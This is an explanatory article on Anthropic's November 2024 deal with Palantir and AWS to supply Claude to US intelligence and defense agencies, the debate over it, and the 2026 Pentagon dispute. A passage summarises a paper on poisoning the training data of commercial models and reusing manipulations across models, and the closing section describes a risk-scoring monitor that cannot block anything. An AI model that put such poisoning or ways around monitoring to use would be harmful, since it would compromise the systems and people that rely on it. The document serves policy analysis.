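# Anthropic's 2024 deal with Palantir and AWS to supply Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies

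## What Anthropic agreed to in November 2024

On 7 November 2024, the American companies Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced that US intelligence and defense agencies could use Claude inside classified computer systems. Claude is Anthropic's family of large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and can then read, summarise and write it. Officials would use Claude through software from Palantir, a data-analysis company whose main customers include military, intelligence and police agencies. The models would run on computers supplied by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Similar deals were no longer rare by late 2024, but this one started an argument because Anthropic's founders had set the company up to put AI safety first.

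Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its board may weigh safety, ethics and effects on society alongside profit in ordinary business decisions. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened a later lawsuit against the US government, the company began with research, adversarial testing and policy work and earned a reputation as an advocate of safer AI. Lawyers write complaints to present their client favorably, but Anthropic had this reputation before the lawsuit. In mid-2024 it had let the UK's AI Safety Institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Three weeks before the Palantir announcement, *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) reported that Anthropic had come first in a Swiss startup's test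 of how well leading models complied with the EU's AI Act, scoring 0.89 out of 1 against an average of about 0.75.

Palantir had nearly the opposite reputation. Lazzaro wrote that any mention of the firm "raises red flags" for many people in technology, citing its surveillance and predictive policing tools, its long-running contract to help US immigration authorities track undocumented immigrants, and its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project that thousands of Google employees had protested against in 2018. Amazon was selling cloud services to the partnership and, as Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* noted, was also a key investor in Anthropic.

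### How an analyst would reach Claude

According to Anthropic and Palantir's joint press release, Anthropic provided the Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 models. Palantir provided its AI Platform (AIP), the software through which an agency's staff would use the models, and a secure environment to host them. AWS provided the cloud infrastructure for that environment and SageMaker, a service that runs machine-learning models for customers. Claude had already gone live in AIP earlier that month.

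In rough outline, an analyst would open AIP on her agency's classified system and ask a question about a set of documents. AIP would pass the question and the relevant text to a Claude model running on AWS, inside Palantir's secure environment. The answer would appear in AIP, without her needing an Anthropic account, and she would decide what to do with it.

That environment held an accreditation called Impact Level 6 (IL6), which the Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency grants to cloud systems fit to hold data classified up to "secret". IT Brew (2024) correctly placed IL6 just below top secret but called it a security clearance, a term that applies to people rather than systems. The environment was not approved for top secret material, which includes some of the most sensitive intelligence. IL6 governs only where data may be stored and does not limit what an agency may do with a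 model.

Anthropic and Palantir named broad, bland tasks: processing large amounts of complex data quickly, spotting patterns and trends, streamlining document review, and helping officials make better-informed decisions "in time-sensitive situations while preserving their decision-making authorities". The last item is broad enough to cover an officer with an hour to approve an operation. The only concrete case in the release came from insurance, where Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that 78 AI agents built on AIP and Claude had cut one American insurer's underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. Sankar promised the same advantage to the US government "and its allies", a wider group than the agencies in the headline. The release did not mention Anthropic's usage rules.

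Anthropic had already been selling two of its smaller models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, in an AWS marketplace for the US intelligence community since June. The November deal added the newer models and, more importantly, put Claude inside software that agencies already used for their daily work. The deal seems to have served its purpose. By March 2026, Palantir's customers had used Anthropic's models to find patterns across large volumes of classified data, according to Holmes, Muppidi and colleagues in *Anthropic-Palantir Partnership at Risk After Pentagon Decision*.

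### What the published terms allowed

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), its public rules for customers, took effect on 6 June and was in force that November. One clause lets the company sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adjust the policy's restrictions to suit the customer's mission and legal powers, provided Anthropic judges the contract's limits and safeguards adequate. The clause does not exempt any restriction from negotiation, and it was still in the policy in 2026.

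In a post that same June, Anthropic explained how it had used this power. It had written a set of contractual exceptions for "carefully selected government agencies", which let them use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". The post gave three illustrations:

- combating human trafficking;
- identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns;
- warning of potential military activities in advance, which would leave time for diplomacy to prevent or deter them.

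All other restrictions in the Usage Policy remained, and Anthropic singled out those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship, and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions also covered only models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) "at present". ASL-2 is a tier in the Responsible Scaling Policy, under which Anthropic matches its precautions to how dangerous it thinks a model could be. Including a more capable model in a higher tier would have required a new decision, which the words "at present" left Anthropic free to make at any time.

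The June post came out five months before the Palantir deal, but an Anthropic employee who checked inside the company that November wrote publicly that the post's terms governed the deal. Consistent with this, Anthropic told a federal court in 2026 that its government addendum to the Usage Policy permits the analysis of lawfully collected foreign intelligence, which the policy forbids to civilian customers.

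Anthropic also kept a support page about exceptions to the Usage Policy, and its wording differs from the June post in two ways. It adds domestic surveillance to the list of uses that stay forbidden, which probably changes little, since both lists open with "including" and the exception was for foreign intelligence in any case. The more important difference is in the use of "for example". The June post uses it to present the whole set of exceptions as one instance of how Anthropic was adapting its contracts to governments. The support page uses it to present foreign intelligence analysis as something Anthropic "may allow" selected government entities to do. Read strictly, the support page leaves open whether there are other exceptions, as critics on the forum LessWrong quickly pointed out. It is at least as likely that someone in customer support was summarising the June post loosely, but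 Anthropic could have settled the matter with one sentence and did not.

Some press coverage was even less precise. Futurism, crediting TechCrunch, reported that since June Anthropic's terms of service had included exceptions for "military and intelligence use". The phrases Futurism quoted about sabotage campaigns and early warning match the June post, but its summary is too broad. The exceptions were in contracts with selected agencies, which could include military ones, and they covered only intelligence analysis.

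### Three requests

Suppose that an agency which holds the exceptions puts three requests to Claude through AIP.

The first task is to summarise a batch of intercepted messages between foreign officials. An ordinary customer who did this would break the Usage Policy, which forbids tracking a person's communications without consent. It is the clearest example of what the exceptions were meant to allow. The published terms permit it if the agency collected the messages lawfully, the messages are classified no higher than secret and the model is at ASL-2. The terms don't specify how to handle a batch that includes messages from Americans, beyond requiring that the analysis be lawful and foreign.

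If the agency asked Claude to draft a covert influence campaign aimed at voters abroad, the exceptions would not cover the request, because they let an agency identify such campaigns but not run them. The ban on disinformation would apply if the campaign relied on falsehoods. An agency might answer that it would hide only the authorship and that every statement would be true. Anthropic forbade fake personas that mislead people about where a message comes from, but only "without consent or legal right", and a government acting under its own covert-action laws could claim a legal right. A separate rule would still forbid promoting a political candidate, party or position. The published terms therefore bar the request in nearly every case, but the support page leaves room for a contract that waives these rules for a particular agency.

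The hardest request to judge is one to rank possible strike targets. Anthropic's June post kept the ban on the "design or use of weapons", and choosing what to hit looks like part of using a weapon. But the weapons rule in the 2024 Usage Policy covers producing, modifying, designing, marketing and distributing weapons, not using them. The ban on "battlefield management applications" fits better, but it is in the same clause as the ban on tracking people's communications. The exceptions had to loosen that clause so that agencies could read intercepts, and the contracts may have loosened all of it or only the part about communications. Anthropic's statement that all other restrictions remained favours the narrower reading, under which ranking targets was forbidden. Even then, an analyst could split the task into questions that each look like permitted analysis, such as which site is most active,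 which one houses the commander and which would be hardest to replace. The published terms did not define where analysis ends and targeting begins. This gap became harder to ignore after press reports, recounted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), that Claude had helped US forces capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

Only the contract could close such gaps, and the companies never published it. The press release's legal boilerplate mentions "the amount and the terms of the contract" but gives neither. Lazzaro cited a count of 83 active Pentagon contracts for generative AI, worth between $4 million and $60 million each, which suggests the usual price range but not the price of this deal. The companies did not name the agencies involved or say how long the arrangement would run. They also did not explain how Anthropic could choose agencies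 "carefully" when the agencies were Palantir's customers. The Usage Policy says Anthropic's Trust and Safety team will monitor for violations, but the public documents do not explain how that team would see into a classified system run by another company.

### The other labs that autumn

Only days earlier, Meta had offered its Llama models to US defense and national security agencies through more than a dozen partners, including Palantir and AWS. Its president of global affairs, Clegg (2024), set out the offer in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* and was more open about military uses than Anthropic was. One partner, Scale AI, was adapting Llama for missions such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". Clegg argued that some country's open models would become the world standard, and that it was better for democracies if those models were American rather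 than Chinese.

*Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, an article from that month, grouped Meta and Anthropic as companies that had changed their stance on military and intelligence work, and observed that both relied on established contractors to meet the government's security and procurement rules. The comparison is fair about the method but a little unfair about the timing, since Anthropic had changed its terms in June and said so publicly.

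OpenAI had moved first. Lazzaro reported that it removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024, and that in August Microsoft and Palantir partnered to bring AI services centred on GPT-4 to defense and intelligence agencies in classified environments. Palantir was therefore already working with a rival's model when it reached its deal with Anthropic, which bears on how much difference a refusal by Anthropic would have made. In October, OpenAI (2024) set out its approach to national security work. It was already helping the Pentagon's research agency DARPA with cyber defense and wanted more such partnerships, but its rules still prohibited using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. The two safety-minded labs thus had similar written policies, though Anthropic's permission was narrower and covered a single kind of work.

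OpenAI published that statement on the day President Biden issued a national security memorandum meant to speed up the government's adoption of AI. Donald Trump won the presidential election two weeks later, and the companies announced their deal two days after the vote. The Washington Times (2024) expected the change of administration not to slow the military's AI overhaul. The change mattered to Anthropic because it had tied its exceptions to "legally authorized" analysis, and the officials who would decide what the law authorized were about to be replaced.

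## The arguments for and against the deal

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defended the deal in *evhub's Shortform*, his page of short posts on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk. He disclosed that he worked at Anthropic and had shown the company the post before publishing it, but said the views were his own. The disclosure deserves some weight because outsiders cannot know what he would have published if Anthropic had objected. However, part of his team's job is to look for mistakes Anthropic might be making, and he did not think the deal was one.

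### Hubinger's case

Hubinger argued that the US government is an extremely important actor for anyone who takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously. He did not say why, but a government can regulate AI companies, restrict chip sales and build dangerous systems of its own. He also argued that trying to block the government from using AI is not a viable strategy. If officials will use some model whatever Anthropic does, the company only has to decide which uses to support. Hubinger accepted that Anthropic should think very carefully before crossing certain lines, which he did not specify, and judged intelligence analysis "definitely fine".

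Hubinger's last premise was about the scope of AI safety work. In the column *The Problem With Everything-Bagel Liberalism*, the journalist Ezra Klein had complained that liberals load public projects with so many worthy aims that they struggle to build anything. Hubinger worried about an "Everything-Bagel AI Safety", in which a lab trying to prevent catastrophes must also prevent every government misuse of its models. No lab could meet that standard and still have government customers, and trying to would distract from preventing catastrophes.

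This argument supports dealing with a government but doesn't necessarily justify selling to it. Anthropic could brief officials and let public institutes test its models, as it had already done in Britain, without supplying intelligence agencies through Palantir. A defender of the deal therefore also has to argue that supplying the government achieves something that briefings do not. Perhaps officials listen more closely to a company whose product they use every day, or perhaps agencies make fewer dangerous mistakes with a careful company's model than with a rival's. Both are plausible, though Hubinger argued for neither.

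Another commenter in the thread defended the deal by arguing that, without it, the US government would more likely build its own language models on the National Security Agency's computing clusters than go without them. Someone else suggested that Anthropic might gain experience running its models in high-security environments. That could matter for catastrophic risk, because a lab with weak security may have its most capable models stolen. But Palantir ran the secure environment in this deal, so it is unclear how much Anthropic's own staff would learn. The experience also had a downside. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who argued during Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon that the government would not have been threatening Anthropic if the company had never built the means to handle classified material.

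A self-described "common critic of Anthropic" largely agreed with Hubinger, and thought that military technology and intelligence analysis contribute very little to the risks from AI. But the critic worried that work with the Pentagon might cloud Anthropic's own thinking and make it harder for the government and the public to hold the company to account. This is a problem for Hubinger's argument, because if the point of engaging with the government is to improve how it handles AI, a commercial tie that makes each side slower to criticise the other defeats some of that purpose.

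### Objections on LessWrong

The most practical objection was that Anthropic could not check what the agencies did. One commenter pointed out that nothing in the announcement limited the deal to intelligence analysis, and that US agencies run disinformation campaigns, such as one against vaccines in the Philippines. The Anthropic employee who had checked inside the company replied that the June 2024 terms still applied, including their ban on disinformation. A critic called this a "nondenial denial" because of the words "for example". They wanted Anthropic to promise to publish every exception it made, and added that very few employees had probably seen the contracts.

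Publishing the exceptions would have shown what the rules were, but not whether agencies followed them. The same critic recalled that laws against spying on Americans had not prevented the surveillance that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, exposed in 2013, and that Facebook's rules had not stopped US agencies from running disinformation on Facebook. The critic wrote that if the work is classified and out of Anthropic's reach, there is no good reason to expect a contract to restrain an agency that thinks it important to go further. This probably understates the force of contracts a little, since agencies employ lawyers who read them, and an official who breaks one risks a leak and the loss of a supplier. The critic also sensibly proposed letting a few Anthropic employees review how agencies used the models. The critic found it telling that Anthropic, which employs many people who study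 how to keep AI systems within human intentions, had published an arrangement with no visible way to keep its customers within the rules.

Commenters also disagreed about how much a usage policy is worth. One who mostly agreed with Hubinger found Anthropic's ban on weapons work reassuring, but guessed that it was too strict. Someone replied that people should not read usage policies as commitments. Anthropic could be expected to allow weapons development once it became highly profitable, they argued, and nobody could then accuse it of breaking a promise. The policy's clause on government customers supports that reading, because it lets Anthropic loosen restrictions by contract. The best reply is that outsiders notice when a published rule changes, which gives Anthropic some reason not to change it. Reporters who covered the Palantir deal did notice the June exceptions.

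A more technical objection concerned training. Its author put the chance that alignment (getting an AI system to want what its makers intend) is easy enough for present-day methods at roughly 15%. In the other 85% of cases, training does not reliably determine how a powerful model behaves, so a bit of military training changes little. In the easy cases, things go well because training shapes the model, so training it to help kill people would shape it badly. The author admitted that the argument was basic, but thought the field too confused about alignment to dismiss basic arguments. The reply was that this had very little to do with the news. That seems right about November 2024, since Anthropic was offering its existing Claude 3 and 3.5 models and the announcement did not mention training them for combat. The objection applies to later military training, which the deal might make easier.

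One commenter warned that the deal would wear down the moral inhibitions people in San Francisco have about building defense and intelligence tools, and that companies there would eventually sell the best surveillance software to dictators. Anyone involved might end up with "the blood of millions of people" on their hands. As evidence, the commenter said Saudi Arabia had already executed people over social media posts found with software from Western developers. Another person preferred that the NSA build its own models, because the agency would not sell them to Saudi Arabia and most people in San Francisco already regard working there as morally grey at best. But Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all moved towards defense work before Anthropic's announcement, so the inhibitions were already weak. Still, a company with Anthropic's reputation probably does more than Meta to make such work respectable.

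Stephen Fowler, another commenter, found Hubinger's explanation "overly convenient", since it spared Hubinger from risking his job. Fowler later conceded that his opening was too confrontational, but he stood by his questions about how long Hubinger had studied the effects of US intelligence work before deciding that helping it seemed fine, and what future event would make him call the partnership a mistake. Fowler gave a hypothetical example of such an event, in which a pro-American despot tortures and kills tens of thousands of union activists and their families, using a list that US analysts had compiled with Claude from social media and mobile phone data.

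Ben Pace replied that it is good for staff at such companies to discuss criticism in public at all, and that heavy demands would discourage them. Pace, who was himself critical of Anthropic, found it odd that Fowler had drawn the line here. To Pace's knowledge, Anthropic's leaders had almost never debated their best critics about whether to build potentially lethal minds at all, which he considered far riskier than working with the US military. Fowler answered that he did not expect high standards from Anthropic's staff but did expect them from LessWrong's readers, who had received the post warmly. Fowler's suspicion does not refute Hubinger, because a convenient belief can be true. Fowler's question about future events is better, because answering it would mean naming something that could count against the deal.

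One person had little objection to the US military but worried about ties to Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded Palantir. Hubinger's premises do not address this concern, because they support supplying the government, which Anthropic had already been doing through an AWS marketplace since June. Defending the choice of Palantir would require showing that its software made Claude much more useful to agencies, which is likely, and that this benefit justified the association, which is harder to judge.

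### Criticism beyond LessWrong

Users of the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, many of whom support AI safety work, paid the deal little attention. The topic history on the forum's *Anthropic* page lists one post about it from autumn 2024, a linkpost reproducing TechCrunch's news report. The report was neutral in tone and noted that Anthropic would adjust its restrictions partly according to an agency's "willingness to engage in ongoing dialogue".

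The only comment underneath was critical. The commenter accepted that agencies would mostly use Claude for ordinary requests, but wrote that Anthropic had no way to guarantee this by policy, least of all on Amazon hardware that it could neither control nor inspect. The commenter regarded the test of how cooperative an agency was as lip service until Anthropic had a proven way to judge it. The comment ended by charging that Anthropic no longer took safety to mean preventing AI from doing harm, only preventing it from doing unintended harm.

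Reporters mostly wrote about hypocrisy. Futurism opened with "So much for putting safety first" and asked whether Anthropic was motivated by money as it sought funding at a rumoured valuation of $40 billion. Ars Technica, in an article that Creative Collaboration reposted as *Claude AI to process secret government data through new Palantir deal* (2024), quoted the commentator Nabeel Qureshi, who invited readers to imagine telling Anthropic's founders in 2021 that within three years they would be sending their model "straight to the military frontlines". His remark is fair about how much Anthropic had changed in three years, but it overstates the deal, since the companies had announced access for officials through a secure cloud.

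Both outlets also noted that language models sometimes invent facts. Ars Technica observed that these errors can be hard to detect and would be a problem even if nobody ever used Claude to target a person. For example, an analyst with no time to read 400 intercepted messages might ask for a summary and receive one that mentions a meeting that never took place. She would be unlikely to catch the error because she had not read the messages. The companies gave an assurance that officials would keep their decision-making authority, but this offers little protection if the officials base their decisions on the summary.

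*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024), published a month before the deal, made a fuller case against using commercial models for military work. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West worked at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and Meredith Whittaker at the messaging service Signal. They argued that policy debate had focused on whether AI could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a danger they considered hypothetical, while militaries were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance and finding targets. Their examples were Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems that draw on personal data and whose faulty predictions, they wrote, had contributed to a heavy civilian death toll in Gaza. The paper acknowledges that these are not language models, so they are better evidence of how an army may use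 an unreliable targeting tool than of how Claude would perform.

The complaint closely fits the terms of Anthropic's deal. Anthropic limited its exceptions to ASL-2 models, and it assigns these safety levels mainly by whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, for instance by guiding someone through making a biological weapon. A model that poses little risk of catastrophe can still be very good at working out where a particular person sleeps. The ASL-2 condition therefore offered almost no protection against the uses that worried Khlaaf and colleagues.

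Khlaaf and colleagues also made a security argument. Developers train commercial models on huge amounts of web text, which an enemy can poison by planting material in advance. Developers also cannot trace all the data and human labour that went into a finished model. Attackers can work out ways to manipulate one model and reuse them on others. IL6 accreditation does not help much with this because it does not cover the model's origins. They concluded that it may be necessary to keep commercial models out of military systems altogether, but doubted that models built only for the military would be enough, because those would still make mistakes and could still leak their training data through their answers. If they are right, the LessWrong argument over whether Anthropic or the NSA should supply the model left out the option of using no such model for this work.

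### Where the two sides part

Much of the dispute is about whether written limits on Claude's use work, whether the government would have got anything different if Anthropic had refused, and whether military misuse counts as an "AI safety" issue at all.

Besides the problem of inspection, an agency may not need to break a written limit if it can reinterpret it. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Scientific American in 2026 that "whole armies of lawyers" were trying to work out what illegal surveillance of Americans means. A more pessimistic article in Tech Policy Press argued that only brakes built into the model itself would reliably deter the Pentagon, and that these would be bad for business. The parties can also agree to change the limits. In his 2026 *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive listed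 operational planning among the government's uses of Claude, which goes well beyond the intelligence analysis that Hubinger had defended.

History supports Hubinger on the effect of a refusal. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* recounts that Palantir took over Project Maven when Google withdrew. Gizmodo pointed out that Anthropic was also joining a business Palantir had already begun with Microsoft's models. Tao Lin thought the deal was probably good but disputed that shutting the government out was hopeless. He wrote that bureaucracy stalls many military projects, and that an established contractor with an exclusive deal might delay the government's AI work by two years or more. That is possible, but with several labs competing for the work, one company's refusal would more likely have changed which model the agencies used than whether they had one. Critics concerned about quality or the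 example Anthropic set can accept this and still object, but keeping language models out of intelligence work would have required every lab to refuse.

### Does military misuse belong to AI safety?

This last disagreement depends on what people value and how they use a word, so no event could settle it. Researchers often distinguish accidents, in which a system does something its operators did not want, from misuse, in which it does what its user wants and someone else is harmed. The extreme case of an accident is an AI that escapes human control. The commenter on the EA Forum accused Anthropic of caring only about accidents.

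Anthropic does treat deliberate misuse of Claude as a safety problem. It wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy partly to keep people from using Claude to make weapons of mass destruction, and its Usage Policy is largely a list of harms that users might intend. It is harder to answer the narrower criticism that Anthropic guarded against misuse by criminals and terrorists, then relaxed one of its rules for customers with far more power to do harm than most criminals have.

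Hubinger could reply that a safety lab should work on catastrophes, and that an agency reading the wrong person's messages is not causing one. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but some government misuse could be catastrophic, so it is still a safety issue. One commenter who mostly agreed with him granted that certain autonomous weapons would make coups easier. In a later discussion on his page about what Anthropic should do differently, another commenter asked for safeguards against any leader or small group using a lab's AI to seize power. Amodei wrote in 2026 that in a narrow set of cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values".

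A commenter in that later discussion gave a better reason for setting misuse aside. The commenter argued that work against misuse tends to pull a lab into zero-sum conflicts, whereas practically everyone can agree that human extinction is bad, so it makes sense for some institutions to stick to dangers that all sides want to avoid. The commenter also blamed fear of misuse for much of the race to build powerful AI, since the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had each worried that someone else would get there first and impose their values on the world. This is a serious argument, but it's hard to use in defence of the deal, because a company that supplies one country's intelligence agencies has already taken a side. Anthropic did not do so reluctantly, either. Platformer described it in 2026 as mostly "quite enthusiastic about defense work".

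Engineers have an older meaning of safety. Before they approve a system for work on which lives depend, they ask whether it is reliable enough for that particular job. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI developers of "safety revisionism", meaning that they replace such established methods with vague alternatives that speed up military adoption and lower the standard. Whatever the developers' motives, the engineers' question applies to the analyst with her 400 messages. If Claude invents a meeting and an officer orders a strike because of it, the result is an accident even in the narrow sense, because nobody intended it. A lab that cares only about unintended harm therefore still has to care about how well its model does intelligence work.

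Hubinger was right that a safety company need not prevent every misuse of its models, and ordinary intelligence analysis is reasonable to allow. But his argument depends on government use becoming a safety problem at some point, and he mentioned such limits without specifying one. When Fowler asked what would change Hubinger's mind, he was asking him to specify that limit.

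## What happened when the limits were tested

Anthropic had to specify its own limits once the Pentagon asked it to drop them. The main events were these:

- July 2025: The Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling.
- September 2025: News broke that Anthropic had refused to let contractors use Claude for some federal law-enforcement work, including surveillance of US citizens. The Pentagon also asked Anthropic for the first time to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude, with no limits beyond those in law.
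- 3 January 2026: US forces captured Nicolás Maduro.
- 24 to 27 February 2026: Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's new name for the defense secretary), gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Within hours, the United States launched a major air attack on Iran.
- 3 March 2026: Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security, under two separate laws.
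- 27 August 2026: A federal district court in California set aside one designation.
- 25 September 2026: A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.
- October 2026: By this month the Pentagon had removed Claude. On the 13th, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

The full court had not answered by 20 November. On that day Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

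### Which limits held

Two limits stayed in the written terms, and Anthropic loosened or offered to drop most of the others. In his February statement, Amodei refused to support mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, by which he meant weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. He wrote that neither use had ever been part of Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed as an undisputed fact that the military's version of the Usage Policy had always prohibited both.

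The June 2024 exceptions covered only foreign intelligence analysis and left the ban on malicious cyber operations in place. By January 2026, according to the district court, the terms for the Pentagon's software suppliers also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Few people who read the June 2024 post would have expected Anthropic to permit a cyberattack, even if a government lawyer could argue that an authorised one is not "malicious".

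The permissions grew in stages. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic built for national security customers, through partners' software. When Anthropic announced these models that June, The Washington Times (2025) reported that the company expected agencies to use them for operational support and strategic planning as well as intelligence analysis. Anthropic said in its complaint that Claude Gov is less likely than civilian versions to refuse requests about military operations. The announcement came before the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses", so that demand cannot explain the move into planning.

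Military use may have begun earlier. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes an April 2026 order in which the appeals court wrote that the Pentagon began using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024. This is weak evidence that anyone broke the 2024 terms, because the phrase would also cover an analyst who used Claude to read intercepts before a raid.

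Anthropic offered its largest loosening of the restrictions during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI models. It agreed to drop most of them if it could keep the two that Amodei later defended. The talks failed, so some other restrictions remained until the break. Fortune (2026) reported that these included a ban on "lethal" or "kinetic" military uses. If so, it is hard to see how the terms could have allowed Claude's use in a raid in which people were shot. Yet Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use in question, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to it. Perhaps Fortune described the ban too broadly, or perhaps both sides thought that helping the people who ran a raid did not count as a lethal use.

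Amodei defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that the law was out of date. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a full picture of a person's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore not prevent mass surveillance. He defended the limit on weapons mainly by arguing that today's models are too unreliable and that proper guardrails do not yet exist. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and he offered to help the Pentagon improve their reliability. Anthropic had kept a general restriction on the design or use of weapons in 2024, but by 2026 it was insisting on a ban, for the time being, on just one class of weapons.

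A senior official complained in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* that both categories had large grey areas and that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier. Albergotti (2026), in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, compared Anthropic to a fighter jet maker, which might warn the military that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G-force but would not demand a guarantee that no pilot will exceed it. The comparison is fair for weapons, since the military has its own reasons to avoid a product that fails, but it works less well for surveillance, where the harm falls on the people being watched and the customer may be satisfied.

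Anthropic had already enforced its surveillance limit in 2025, when it turned away contractors who worked with federal law-enforcement agencies. Albergotti wrote that the refusal put the company at odds with White House officials. This is the best evidence that Anthropic took the limit seriously. But those contractors had asked for permission, so we can learn little from their case about customers who don't ask.

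### Venezuela and Iran

Claude's part in the Maduro raid is uncertain. Axios's *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* cites two sources who said the military used Claude during the operation, not just to prepare for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did, though the military had previously used it to analyse satellite imagery and intelligence. Albergotti wrote that Claude appeared, through AIP, on the screens of officials monitoring the raid, but that it "played no meaningful role". People at Palantir had told him that language models usually make up 10% to 20% of a custom Palantir application. That figure describes the models' share of the software, not how much a decision depends on them, and Palantir has a commercial interest in making its own share look large.

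Cuba and Venezuela said dozens of their soldiers and security personnel died in the raid. Even if Claude did very little, the raid was very different from the early warnings for diplomats that Anthropic had described in June 2024.

The Iran war was a harder test. In its complaint, Anthropic cited a press report that the attack began with the help of its tools, hours after Trump had banned them. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the military to combine intelligence data and help staff find and rank targets. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Planners can approve targets weeks ahead and many officers can work at once, so that average isn't the time an officer had to consider each target. It's also unclear from the total how many of the targets Claude had helped to find or rank. But a commander who wants to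 strike at that pace has a strong reason to accept a ranked list without rechecking the evidence behind it.

None of this crossed Amodei's line on weapons, as long as a person chose or approved each target. Ranking targets had been the hardest case under the 2024 terms, and Anthropic forbade it on the narrower reading of those terms. Amodei did not list target ranking among the uses he refused in 2026, and he called partially autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy".

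Accounts conflict over what part AI played, if any, in the strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Showing that the target had passed through Maven would not be enough to blame Claude, since an outdated database entry can mislead a careful officer working without a language model. It would also be difficult to clear Claude, because a wrong summary at an early stage could shape a target list that people later approved. The strike is therefore poor evidence about whether Anthropic should have signed in 2024. But a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not prevent a similar strike, because a person can approve a target and still be wrong about who is inside.

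### What Anthropic could see and control

Critics in 2024 doubted that Anthropic could check what its customers did, and Anthropic has since told the courts that it cannot. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that once a partner deploys Claude for military operations, Anthropic cannot directly see how the military uses it or enforce the Usage Policy. The district court accepted this and added that Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the safeguard cannot block anything. Anthropic also cannot read the prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down. To change how Claude behaves, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations.

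These admissions helped Anthropic in court, where it had to rebut the claim that it might disable Claude during a war. But they were hard to reconcile with its spokesperson's statement to Axios in February that it worked closely with partners "to ensure compliance". A source told Axios that the company was confident the military had complied with the Usage Policy in all cases. Anthropic could not see any of the prompts, so that confidence must have depended largely on what Palantir and the Pentagon told it.

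According to Albergotti, an Anthropic official discussed the Maduro raid with a senior Palantir executive at one of the companies' regular check-ins. The executive got the impression that Anthropic disapproved, and reported the conversation to the Pentagon. A senior official gave Axios a slightly different account, saying that an Anthropic executive had contacted Palantir to ask whether the raid had involved Claude. Anthropic called Albergotti's account false and said that it had not discussed the operation with any partner "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

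The court record only partly resolves this dispute. In a sworn declaration, Michael said that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The Pentagon's files do not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, objected on moral or legal grounds, or had some other concern. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, but he wrote that the executive's question raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. A supplier with no other way to see its customer's work would hesitate to ask again after that reaction. Anthropic later suggested to the appeals court that the episode was a misunderstanding, which is consistent with its denial if the Palantir executive mistook a technical question for a moral one.

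Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time when it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic denied ever asking for a role in approving operations. Both accounts could be sincere, because exceptions by telephone would have given the military more freedom than the written terms did, but would also have required someone at Anthropic to make a decision during an operation.

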